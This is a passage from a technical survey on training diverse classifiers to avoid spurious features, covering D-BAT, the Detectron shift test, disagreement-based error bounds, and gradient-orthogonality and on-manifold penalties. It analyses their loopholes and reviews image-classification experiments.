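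$$\delta^\star \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} A_{x+\delta}(h_1, h_2)$$

This works in two dimensions because a point can move only along the two coordinates, and both predict the label. If the networks use the same boundary, a small step from a point well away from it won't make them disagree, so the penalty stays high until the second network changes its boundary.

Pagliardini and colleagues report that the same approach fails for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, which are known to be sensitive to tiny changes. Small changes to each input add up across dimensions. If a classifier adds up its inputs with weights of +1 or −1, and every input may change by $\epsilon$, its total can change by $2\epsilon$ in two dimensions and by $150{,}528\,\epsilon$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two image classifiers that rely on the same concept will therefore usually disagree under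 some invisible perturbation. The search finds this perturbation, which lowers the penalty without requiring the second network to learn a different concept.

### Adding a mark that identifies the dataset

Now each input has a third feature $d$, which is 0 throughout the training data and 1 throughout the unlabeled data. A flip rule gives the first network's answer when $d = 0$ and the opposite answer when $d = 1$. The table compares this rule with a classifier that uses shape.

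| Where the input occurs | Colour $c$ | Shape $s$ | Mark $d$ | Shape classifier | Flip rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabeled data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabeled data | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

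The flip rule fits every label and contradicts the first network on every unlabeled input, yet it never uses shape. Its loss equals the shape classifier's for every $\alpha$, but the two classifiers give opposite answers on all four inputs that occur in neither dataset. The objective doesn't constrain those inputs, so $2^4 = 16$ functions satisfy it perfectly, and the shape classifier is one of them.

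Which of the 16 a network learns depends on which are easy to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge the limitation mentioned earlier, that the mark may be easier to learn than a second concept. For example, a large difference in brightness between the datasets would be easier to learn than the shape of a bird.

If the unlabeled data contain all four combinations of colour and shape, the objective favours the flip rule over the shape classifier, even though only the shape classifier differs meaningfully from the first network. The flip rule still disagrees with the first network on every input, but the shape classifier now agrees with that network on half of them. If every network gives its answers a probability of 0.99, the average penalty is 0.02 for the flip rule and 1.97 for the shape classifier.

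In 2023, Benoit and colleagues used the square from the previous section to study such balanced data when no mark separates the datasets. When the square's two rules conflicted on every unlabeled point, D-BAT recovered the intended rule exactly, but DivDis did not. When the unlabeled points covered the whole square evenly, the best second boundary for D-BAT was the first one with its answers reversed, which gets the training labels wrong.

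A small three-layer neural network also misclassified training points at spurious ratios of 0.25 and 0.5. Some of the unlabeled points lay among the training points, so the network could not disagree on the unlabeled points and still fit the training points. With a mark such as $d$, it could do both. A user can at least see errors on the training data, but the flip rule produces none.

### What could serve as the mark

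Image contrast is an obvious candidate in medical data. The Camelyon17 images from the usual test hospital have visibly higher contrast than the others because that hospital used different equipment or methods to produce them. File compression could also identify a dataset. If someone saved the unlabeled photographs at a lower JPEG quality, they would have faint edges between eight-by-eight-pixel blocks.

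In other datasets the mark is the style or subject of the picture. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object, shown in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on the clip art and product pictures, and used the photographs or the artworks as unlabeled data. A network that recognises brushstrokes can identify the artworks without recognising the objects in them.

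Waterbirds has fewer cues of this kind, because its training, validation and test images differ mainly in how often each type of bird appears with each background.

### The experiments

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on six datasets in 2022. Two are called dominoes because each image places one small picture above another. One is the digit-and-vehicle dataset described earlier, with the digit on top, and the other has a coat or a dress in place of the vehicle. In both, the digit matches the lower picture in training but is random at test time. The digit is a much easier cue than the lower picture because the brightness of the middle pixels is enough to tell a 0 from a 1.

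The table gives the accuracy of the better of two D-BAT networks, chosen by accuracy on labelled validation images. For the coloured digits and the dominoes, the misleading cue was random in those images, so the choice was close to oracle selection. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from neither the training nor the test distribution.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled test images | D-BAT, other unlabeled images |
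|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Ordinary training scored differently on two datasets in the last column's setting. It scored 27.1% on the coloured digits, with five classes instead of ten, and 51.7% on Office-Home.

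The results for the coloured digits and the dominoes are strong evidence that D-BAT's second network learned a second concept. On test digits with random colours, a network that only reversed the colour classifier's answers would score about 10%. On the dominoes, a network that only reversed the digit classifier's answers would be right when the digit and the clothing conflicted and wrong when they matched, and would score 50%. D-BAT's second network scored 90.2% and 94.8%, so it must have used the shape of the coloured digits and the clothing on the dominoes.

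The 73.3% for vehicles is harder to interpret. The network must have used the vehicle to some extent, but on some images it may also have given the opposite of the label the digit predicts. Separate scores for images where the digit matches the vehicle and images where it doesn't would help to settle this. If cars and trucks are just hard to tell apart, errors should be about equally common in both groups. Reversing the digit's label would cause errors mainly where the two match.

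The last column comes closest to a direct test for dataset recognition. For the vehicle dominoes, the unlabeled images had frogs, cats and other subjects in place of cars and trucks, so "no vehicle" would have worked perfectly as the mark $d$. A network that reversed its answer only when it saw no vehicle would go back to using the digit on the test images and score 50%. D-BAT scored only slightly better, at 58.0%. Dataset recognition would explain this, but so would the simpler problem that frogs and cats provide little information about how cars differ from trucks.

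The experiment with coloured digits shows that a network doesn't always use a cue that identifies the dataset. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 in random colours as the unlabeled images. The network could have told the unlabeled images apart by their unfamiliar shapes, yet D-BAT reached 90.1% accuracy on the digits 0 to 4.

We can learn less about the second network from the results on natural images. In this version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and in half of the validation and test images. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get about half of the test images right. Ordinary training reached 86.0%, so the first network was already using the bird too. D-BAT's gain of 2.7 points might come from relying more heavily on the bird. Its gain on Office-Home was within the variation between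 runs.

The gain on Camelyon17 is large, but the disagreement penalty there had a weight of only $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. Suppose the first network is certain of its answer and the second gives the opposite class a probability of one in a million. The penalty is then 13.8, which adds 0.000014 to the loss after weighting. A labelled image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01, about 700 times as much. With so little pressure to disagree, it is unclear from accuracy alone whether the second network found another reading of "tumour".

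Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for using small weights. A large network can more easily overfit the unlabeled data and find shortcuts that let it disagree without using different features. And if the first network is already right about most of the unlabeled images, strong pressure to disagree forces the second one to make mistakes.

In 2023, Benoit and colleagues retested D-BAT on celebrity portraits and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the unlabeled data, even when those data came from the same collection as the training data. On the hair-colour task from the previous section, its average accuracy was 84.6% when hair colour and gender always conflicted in the unlabeled images, 82.8% when they were unrelated and 74.6% when they always matched.

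### When recognising new data is the goal

Disagreement can be useful even if it comes from recognising the dataset. In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as unlabeled data for D-BAT. They then tested the ensembles on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. Lower confidence is appropriate here because the images belong to none of the classes the networks were trained to recognise. But networks that had learned only to disagree on unfamiliar images would also produce less confident ensembles, so the result is not evidence that the networks learned different concepts.

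*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses this effect deliberately. Its method, the Detectron, checks whether new data differ from the training data in a way that could harm a classifier's performance. It trains up to five further classifiers to match the original on the training data and contradict it on the new images. It then repeats the procedure with the same number of held-out images from the training distribution. If contradicting the original classifier is clearly easier on the new images, the Detectron reports a shift.

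The weight on disagreement is so small that disagreeing on every new image counts for less than getting one more training label right. Even so, with ten images from the new Camelyon17 hospital, the Detectron detected a shift in 97% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Disagreements within an ordinary ensemble, trained without pressure to disagree, revealed the shift in 10% of trials. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that look very similar to those in CIFAR-10, the Detectron detected the difference in 83% of trials.

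These results show that networks can easily learn to contradict a classifier on data from a new source while staying accurate on the old one. Ginsberg and colleagues say the difference arises because a classifier can disagree on images from the training distribution only by overfitting to those images, while on shifted data it can instead disagree by "learning a distinct pattern that distinguishes the distributions". They did not identify the pattern, and it need not be contrast.

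One result suggests that recognising the source was not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, removing the images on which the classifiers disagreed raised the original classifier's accuracy on the rest. The classifiers therefore disagreed more often on images that the original had misclassified, whereas a pure flip rule would contradict right and wrong answers alike.

With longer training, the classifiers differed in another meaningless way. The gap in disagreement between new and held-out images peaked after about 50 batches, then shrank as the classifiers learned to contradict the original on nearly all images in both sets. The held-out images had no mark distinguishing them from the training set, so the classifiers must have overfitted to individual images. Ginsberg and colleagues stop training if accuracy on the training distribution drops by more than 5%.

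### Restricting the second classifier

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, returned to the worst-case argument and restricted which classifiers may take part in it. They wanted an upper limit on the error of a given classifier $h$ on unlabeled target data. Their method trains a second classifier $h'$, called a critic, to maximise

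$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')$$

where $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_S$ are the rates of disagreement on the target and training distributions. The true target error equals the training-distribution error plus $\Delta(h, y^\star)$, where $y^\star$ is the true labelling. If the critic's $\Delta$ is at least as large as that of $y^\star$, using it in place of the unknown value gives an upper limit, apart from a small correction for sample size.

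An unrestricted critic would easily meet this condition, but the limit would often be 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which compute a weighted sum of either the features that a deep network learned from the training data or that network's outputs.

A linear classifier that sees only $c$ and $d$ cannot implement the flip rule. Suppose its score is $w_c c + w_d d + b$, with a positive score meaning class 1. Under the flip rule, the scores for $(c,d) = (1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ must be positive, so their sum, $w_c + w_d + 2b$, must be positive. The scores for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ must be negative, but they have the same sum, which is a contradiction. A linear classifier that also sees the shape can satisfy all four constraints in the earlier table, but only by giving shape some weight.

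This protection depends on the features. If the deep network already has a feature that responds only to red objects in high-contrast images, a weighted sum can use it to reverse the answer for exactly those images.

In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg tested the limit on many image datasets, including Office-Home. The limit held in almost every case and usually stayed well below 100%, even where accuracy had fallen by as much as 70%. A limit below 100% means the critic failed to contradict the classifier on some target images. Linear critics therefore usually failed to find a complete flip rule, even on datasets with obvious differences in style.

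A critic that disagrees too much does less harm here than in D-BAT. It makes the error bound too pessimistic, but the bound still holds. D-BAT keeps the second classifier as a hypothesis, so a classifier that only recognises the dataset can displace one that learned the intended concept.

*ODD* (2025) continues the work on error bounds by accounting for the region where the training and target distributions overlap. No feature can separate the two datasets in that region, so a critic that disagrees with the classifier there may also disagree with it on the training distribution.

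*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines the smooth losses used in place of disagreement during training. Such a loss is inconsistent if minimising it doesn't guarantee the greatest disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg had already criticised D-BAT's multiclass loss on similar grounds, and their replacement produced more disagreement. A better loss makes the error limit more trustworthy, but for D-BAT it could also make the flip rule easier to find.

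## Orthogonal input gradients: models that rely on single pixels

Methods that compare input gradients need only the labelled training set, unlike DivDis and D-BAT. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) trained several models on the same labels and penalised pairs whose input gradients were not orthogonal (at right angles) at the training points. The aim was for each model to be a separate rule that a person could understand, instead of a blend of rules. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on tabular and medical data, and *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar penalty to images. Other researchers use gradient penalties to defend groups of networks against adversarial attacks.

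### The two penalties

Let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers that each give an input $x$ a single score, where a positive score means "waterbird". The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how quickly $f$'s score rises as each pixel gets brighter. Ross and colleagues call $f$ and $g$ locally independent at $x$ if the small step that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. For a step of size $\epsilon$ along $\nabla g(x)$,

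$$f(x + \epsilon \nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x)$$

The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results. If $f$ responds only to the pixels of a duck and $g$ only to those of the lake, every product is zero, so the dot product is zero.

In 2021, Teney and colleagues added the dot product itself to the training loss, summed over all pairs of models and all training points $x_k$:

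$$\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k} \nabla f_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla f_j(x_k)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues use the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g) = \frac{(\nabla f \cdot \nabla g)^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2\, \|\nabla g\|^2}$$

The squared cosine is 0 for orthogonal gradients and 1 for gradients that point in the same or opposite directions, regardless of their length. The dot product depends on length, so two models with aligned gradients can lower it just by becoming less sensitive to every pixel. It is also negative when the gradients oppose each other, so orthogonal gradients don't minimize it. Even so, Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances and several more elaborate measures in 2021, and none worked better than the dot product.

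### Independence under small random changes

Orthogonality also has a statistical meaning. Add a small random change $\delta$ to the input, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies every pixel independently with variance $\sigma^2$. To a first approximation, the two scores change by

$$\Delta f = \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta g = \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta$$

Both are weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their variances are $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ and $\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla g$. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives their correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

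The mutual information between two quantities is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For two Gaussian variables this is

$$I(\Delta f; \Delta g) = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta f)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta g)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta f)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta g) - \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta f, \Delta g)^2}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the product of the variances leaves

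$$I(\Delta f; \Delta g) = -\frac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 - \cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g)\right)$$

Mutual information is 0 when the gradients are orthogonal and 0.14 when they are 60° apart, and it grows without limit as they become parallel. DivDis also minimises mutual information, but measures it across real target images. Here the variation comes from artificial noise added to each training image, which can brighten one pixel of a blue sky while darkening the pixel next to it.

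### Tests with few inputs

The penalty works well when there are few inputs and each can vary separately. In 2018, Ross and colleagues trained networks on points in a plane, taken only from regions where two rules gave the same label. An ordinary network learned a blend of the rules, while a pair trained with the penalty recovered both fairly well, even when each rule depended on both coordinates. Another problem had eight inputs and four rules, each based on its own pair of inputs. Four penalised networks closely matched the four rules, while logistic regression, decision trees and ordinary neural networks all learned mixtures of them.

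In 2019, Ross and colleagues also found a meaningful difference between models that predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic patient details. Normally trained networks associated high creatinine with a somewhat lower risk of death, which confused intensive-care doctors because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. The networks had relied instead on blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney failure. When the researchers trained a penalised pair, one model linked high creatinine to a higher risk, which helped to reveal that the two measurements carried overlapping information. The difference is meaningful because doctors recognise both measurements, and one can rise without the other in real patients.

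With 1,000 training examples, the penalised models together ranked patients better than networks that differed only in their random seeds (0.711 against 0.684, where 0.5 is chance). With the full dataset of more than a million examples, both groups scored 0.750.

### Two inputs that always match

Now suppose that every natural input has two coordinates with $x_1 = x_2$, and the label is 1 when they are positive. Let $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$. Their gradients are

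$$\nabla f = (1, 0), \qquad \nabla g = (0, 1)$$

The dot product is $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$, the squared cosine is 0, and the mutual information under Gaussian noise is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1 = 0$, so both penalties score $f$ and $g$ as fully independent. But both output 3 on the input $(3, 3)$ and −2 on $(-2, -2)$. Their predictions are identical on every natural input and differ only on inputs that never occur, such as $(1, -1)$.

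The noise in the derivation moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, which takes the input off the line $x_1 = x_2$. A natural change moves both by the same amount $t$, so both scores change by $t$ and their correlation is 1. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2019 appendix and propose comparing the gradients only along directions in which the data vary.

The two coordinates would also match if $x_1$ measured the bird and $x_2$ the background in a training set with a complete spurious correlation. The difference between $f$ and $g$ would then be meaningful, because ducks can appear on lawns outside the training set. The gradients at the training points are the same in both cases, so the penalty is the same whether the match holds only in the training set or everywhere.

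Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have nearly the same values. Suppose a chessboard is laid over the image, and one classifier uses only the pixels under the white squares while another uses only those under the black squares. Their input gradients never overlap, so they are exactly orthogonal, yet both classifiers receive nearly the same picture. Ross and colleagues described this solution in 2018.

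They also described a solution using pixels that never change, such as the black corners of a handwritten digit. Suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$ are two such pixels, always 0, and let $f = x_1 + 10x_3$ and $g = x_1 + 10x_4$. Both classifiers output $x_1$ on every real image. The dot product of their gradients is 1 and each gradient has a squared length of 101, so the squared cosine is $1/101^2$, or about 0.0001. Larger weights on these pixels bring it closer to 0 without changing any prediction. The plain dot product stays at 1 for this pair, but it falls to −99 for $f = x_1 + 10x_3$ and $g = x_1 - 10x_3$. In 2018, Ross and colleagues observed convolutional networks using unchanging pixels in this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

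This is even easier in high dimensions. The squared cosine between two random directions in $D$ dimensions averages $1/D$, which is 0.5 in a plane but about 0.000007 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two image classifiers that share a concept can therefore have almost orthogonal gradients if each is also strongly sensitive to its own random pattern of pixels.

Real tabular data can contain the same kind of redundancy. One of the 2019 datasets describes mushrooms by categories, each with its own input of 0 or 1, so an input that raises two alternative categories at once can't describe a real mushroom. On a random split of the data, the penalty brought the squared cosine to 0, but the correlation between the models' errors was still 0.9. That correlation is unreliable because the models made very few errors, but the squared cosine was also 0 on several other datasets where error correlations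 ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. For models trained without the penalty, the squared cosine had roughly matched the error correlation. The squared cosine therefore seems more useful as a measure of how differently models behave than as a training penalty to increase those differences.

### The four-tile collages

In 2021, Teney and colleagues built the collage dataset that Lee and colleagues later used to test DivDis. Each collage has four grey tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a house number 0 or 1 from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. The training set has 51,200 collages.

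In each of the four test sets, which contain 10,240 collages, only one tile predicts the label. A model that uses only the handwritten digit should therefore score about 100% on one test set and 50% on the others, an average of 62.5%.

The networks received collages shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The table gives the 2021 accuracies under oracle selection, which picks the best model separately for each test set, so the scores in different columns can come from different models. The reference limit for each tile comes from networks trained on collages in which only that tile predicted the label.

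| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |
| 32 random seeds, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Dot-product penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| Dot-product penalty, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Dot-product penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
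| Dot-product penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |

All 32 unpenalised networks relied on the handwritten digit. With the penalty, some models clearly used other tiles. Oracle selection can't explain their scores on those tiles, because the accuracy of a model that guesses on 10,240 collages has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the best of 96 guessing models would typically score about 51%. The models also specialised. With 32 models, the one that did best on house numbers scored 79.3% on them and close to 50% on digits and vehicles.

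These scores show which tile a model uses, but not what it uses within that tile. For the digit, it may use only the middle pixels.

Training the models together was important. When Teney and colleagues trained them one after another, each new model used another pixel of the handwritten digit, because that was the easiest way to differ from the earlier ones. None used a different tile, even though the researchers trained a very large number of models.

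### The 2022 re-examination

In 2022, Teney and colleagues tested the penalty again, as a baseline for a method that also keeps gradients on the data manifold. The penalty alone did much worse than before. Eight models averaged 63.0% with the squared cosine and 64.2% with the dot product, barely above the 62.5% expected from the digit alone. Maps of the input gradients showed that models trained with the penalty alone each relied on one or a few pixels. Teney and colleagues call these trivial solutions and compare them to adversarial examples.

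This is partly because, at any one input, there can be no more mutually orthogonal gradients than pixels. A shrunken collage has 256 pixels, 64 of them in the handwritten digit's tile. So in principle dozens of models could satisfy the penalty inside that tile, if each found enough information there to fit the labels. Teney and colleagues report that it took far more than 32 models before the penalty alone led any of them to use features outside the tile.

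In very large sets, some models did learn to use other tiles. With the dot product, 128 models averaged 79.2%, with 84.9% on house numbers, while with the squared cosine, even 1,024 models averaged only 71.9%, with 58.1% on house numbers.

The gradient maps in the 2021 paper looked more encouraging because each model seemed to respond to a whole region, but low resolution may explain this. Teney and colleagues trained the models for those maps on collages shrunk by a factor of 16 instead of 4, then enlarged the maps with smoothing. If the factor applies to each side, as the factor of 4 does, those collages had only 4 by 4 pixels, or four per tile. A model that relied on one pixel would then have appeared to use a quarter of a tile.

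The accuracies also conflict. With eight models and the dot product, the average was 73.7% in 2021 and 64.2% in 2022. Accuracy on house numbers fell from 82.1% to 53.5%, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap. The reference limit for house numbers was slightly higher in 2022, at 92.4%, so they had not become harder to learn on their own.

The two experiments differed in several ways:

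| Detail | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the collages | Keeps one nearby pixel's value, preserving contrast | Bilinear, giving smoother images |
| Further processing | None reported | Local contrast adjustment; weak noise in dark pixels |
| Hidden layers | Two, with 16 units each | One, with 8 units |
| Training steps | 13,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Smoothing may matter most, because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike. This brings them closer to the $x_1 = x_2$ example and gives the models more interchangeable pixels within the digit. House numbers may also have been harder for the smaller network to learn while an easier digit was available. Neither paper reports an experiment that separates these causes. The 2021 house-number score also varied between runs, by about 6 points with eight models and 10 with 16. The two papers' results are much closer for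 large sets (78.5% with 96 models and 79.2% with 128), so they differ mainly in how many models the penalty needs.

### Copies made by a shared extractor

In large networks, sharing one feature extractor and computing each head's gradient with respect to the features instead of the pixels saves compute. If the extractor is still being trained, it can create the redundant inputs itself. Suppose it computes a feature $u(x)$ that measures how much of the background is water, and outputs this feature in two channels, $h_1 = u(x)$ and $h_2 = u(x)$. One head uses only $h_1$ and another uses only $h_2$. Their gradients with respect to the features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the penalty is zero even though both heads rely on $u(x)$.

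This is worse than the example with two matching pixels, where someone could edit an image so that the two neighbouring pixels differed. Here, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the same function of the image, so no image, natural or edited, can make them differ. Copying the feature doesn't reduce their accuracy on the training labels, so nothing in the loss discourages it. Teney and colleagues conclude that a shared extractor cannot be fine-tuned with this penalty.

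The objective as written in 2021 optimises the extractor along with the heads, but the experiments avoided the problem. The collage networks worked directly on pixels, and the experiments on natural images kept the extractor frozen while the heads trained. Freezing prevents training from making new copies, but it doesn't remove any redundancy the extractor already has.

Computing gradients with respect to the pixels would reveal the copies, because both heads would have the gradient $\nabla u(x)$ and their squared cosine would be 1. But it would also bring back the loopholes that involve individual pixels. DivDis can train its shared extractor without the problem of copies because it compares predictions, and two heads that use copies of one feature in the same way make the same predictions.

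### Activity recognition and PACS

In 2021, Teney and colleagues also tested the dot-product penalty on two more natural image datasets. Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) contains photographs of six activities in places that change between training and testing, such as climbing on rock in training and on ice in testing. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn.

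They trained sets of 64 small classifiers on frozen features and compared gradients multiplied by the features. The table gives the average accuracy of a single model, the accuracy of all 64 combined, and the accuracy of the best one, chosen using the test labels. The PACS figures are averages over the four styles.

| Dataset and training | Average model | All combined | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
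| BAR, no penalty | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR, gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, no penalty | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

The last column partly reflects how much the models' accuracies vary. On PACS, the penalty made them vary much more, in both directions, which tends to raise the best score even if no model has learned a new concept. On BAR, the researchers also used the test labels to choose the strength of the penalty, both for their method and for the alternatives. A user without test labels could not have chosen the best model or the penalty strength this way.

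Spread alone wouldn't raise the average, which improved on both datasets. Teney and colleagues argue that ordinary training already finds the simplest classifiers, so pushing models away from them produces more complex ones, which happen to do better on BAR. A simpler possible explanation is that the method shortens the gradients, which also lowers the dot product. Penalising the length of each model's gradient, without comparing models, reached a best score of 67.0% on BAR, and another method that penalises large outputs reached the same score. The BAR results therefore provide little evidence that the models had learned to use people's appearance instead of the background.

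The best evidence of a useful difference comes from testing PACS models on VLCS, a separate image collection. Teney and colleagues took the model that did best on art paintings and used it, without retraining, to detect horses and people in VLCS. The score, which measures how well a model ranks images containing the object above those without it, rose from 74.6 for the best unpenalised model to 79.7 for the best penalised one. Penalising gradient length gave at most 76.3. Since VLCS played no part in choosing the model, the gain is unlikely to come only from a chance match with the PACS test images. It suggests that the chosen model used features that work across collections, though the score doesn't identify those features or show whether the other 63 models differed meaningfully.

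## Keeping gradients on the data manifold

Two models can satisfy the gradient penalty by responding to changes that never occur in natural images. In 2022, Teney and colleagues added a second penalty that discourages models from responding to such changes.

Models can pick up meaningless sensitivities even when no objective trains them to differ. In an experiment in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), neural networks and tree-based models fitted the same data almost equally well, but their gradients differed substantially. Their predictions also diverged when one input varied on its own, which took the inputs off the data manifold.

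### The on-manifold penalty

The method first learns an approximate manifold from unlabeled images. The simpler version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which can represent only a flat manifold. PCA finds the directions in which the images vary most and keeps the first few. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the part of a gradient $v$ that lies along them is $UU^\top v$.

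The other version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It can represent a curved manifold, where the natural directions of change differ from image to image. To project a gradient at an image $x$, Teney and colleagues multiply it by the autoencoder's derivative at $x$. This keeps changes that the autoencoder can reproduce and mostly removes those it can't, such as one bright green pixel in a blue sky.

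Write $P_x$ for either projection. The on-manifold penalty is the squared distance between a model's input gradient and its projection:

$$\left\| P_x \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x) \right\|^2$$

For $M$ models, the full loss at a training image is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathcal{L}(f_m) + \frac{\lambda_1}{M^2}\sum_{m,n} \cos^2(\nabla f_m, \nabla f_n) + \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{m} \left\| P_x \nabla f_m - \nabla f_m \right\|^2$$

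The label loss and the squared-cosine penalty work as before, and the last term keeps each gradient on the manifold.

Take the earlier example in which every natural input has $x_1 = x_2$, with the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. The manifold is the diagonal line, so the projection is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Projection sends both gradients, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The projected gradients have a cosine of 1, which correctly reflects that the models respond identically to every natural change. Each gradient differs from its projection by 0.5 in both coordinates, so each model's penalty is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$.

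The projection also handles the earlier models $x_1 + 10x_3$ and $x_1 + 10x_4$, where $x_3$ and $x_4$ are pixels that never change. It removes the weights on those pixels, which leaves the two models with identical gradients, and each model receives a penalty of 100.

A hard projection compares the projected gradients, so $f$ and $g$ get the worst possible independence score. The loss above is softer because it still compares the original gradients, which remain orthogonal, and adds a penalty of 0.5 for each model whose gradient leaves the manifold in this way. The models can reduce this penalty by becoming less sensitive to all inputs. For example, $x_1/10$ and $x_2/10$ have penalties of only 0.005 each, and their gradients are still orthogonal. The label loss limits this, because smaller scores make the predictions less confident.

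The hard projection, which Ross and colleagues had already proposed, closes the loophole more fully. But Teney and colleagues report that it failed completely in their early experiments with multilayer networks, because the independence penalty became too difficult to optimise. They therefore used the soft penalty for those networks and the hard projection only for linear classifiers.

### Masked fine-tuning and distillation

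Training with all three terms leaves the models less accurate than they could be, because reducing the penalties conflicts with fitting the labels. The next step therefore removes both penalties and keeps the models different by hiding parts of each image. For every pixel, the procedure finds the model with the largest gradient there and gives the pixel only to that model. The other models get a random value taken from another image in the batch.

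With eight models and collages of 256 pixels, each model keeps an average of 32 pixels, or half a tile. A model that has come to rely on the clothing no longer receives most of the handwritten digit, so it must learn as much as it can from the clothing. This is close to training on collages in which only the clothing predicts the label.

An optional last step, called distillation, combines the two models that are most accurate on labelled validation images from outside the training distribution by training a new network on the pixels visible to either. This is repeated as long as accuracy improves, usually two or three times. The information about which concept the user wants comes from the validation labels, not from distillation.

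### Results on the collages

The table gives the 2022 accuracies on the four-tile collages, again under oracle selection.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference limit | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
| Dot-product penalty alone, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Both penalties, PCA, 8 models | 97.3% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
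| Both penalties, autoencoder, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same after masked fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |

Eight models with the gradient penalty alone had averaged at most 64.2%, so the manifold clearly helped. With it, even four models scored well above chance on every tile. Before fine-tuning, the manifold reduced the number of models needed but did not raise the highest accuracy. The eight models still scored lower than the 128 trained without it, mostly because they classified clothing less well.

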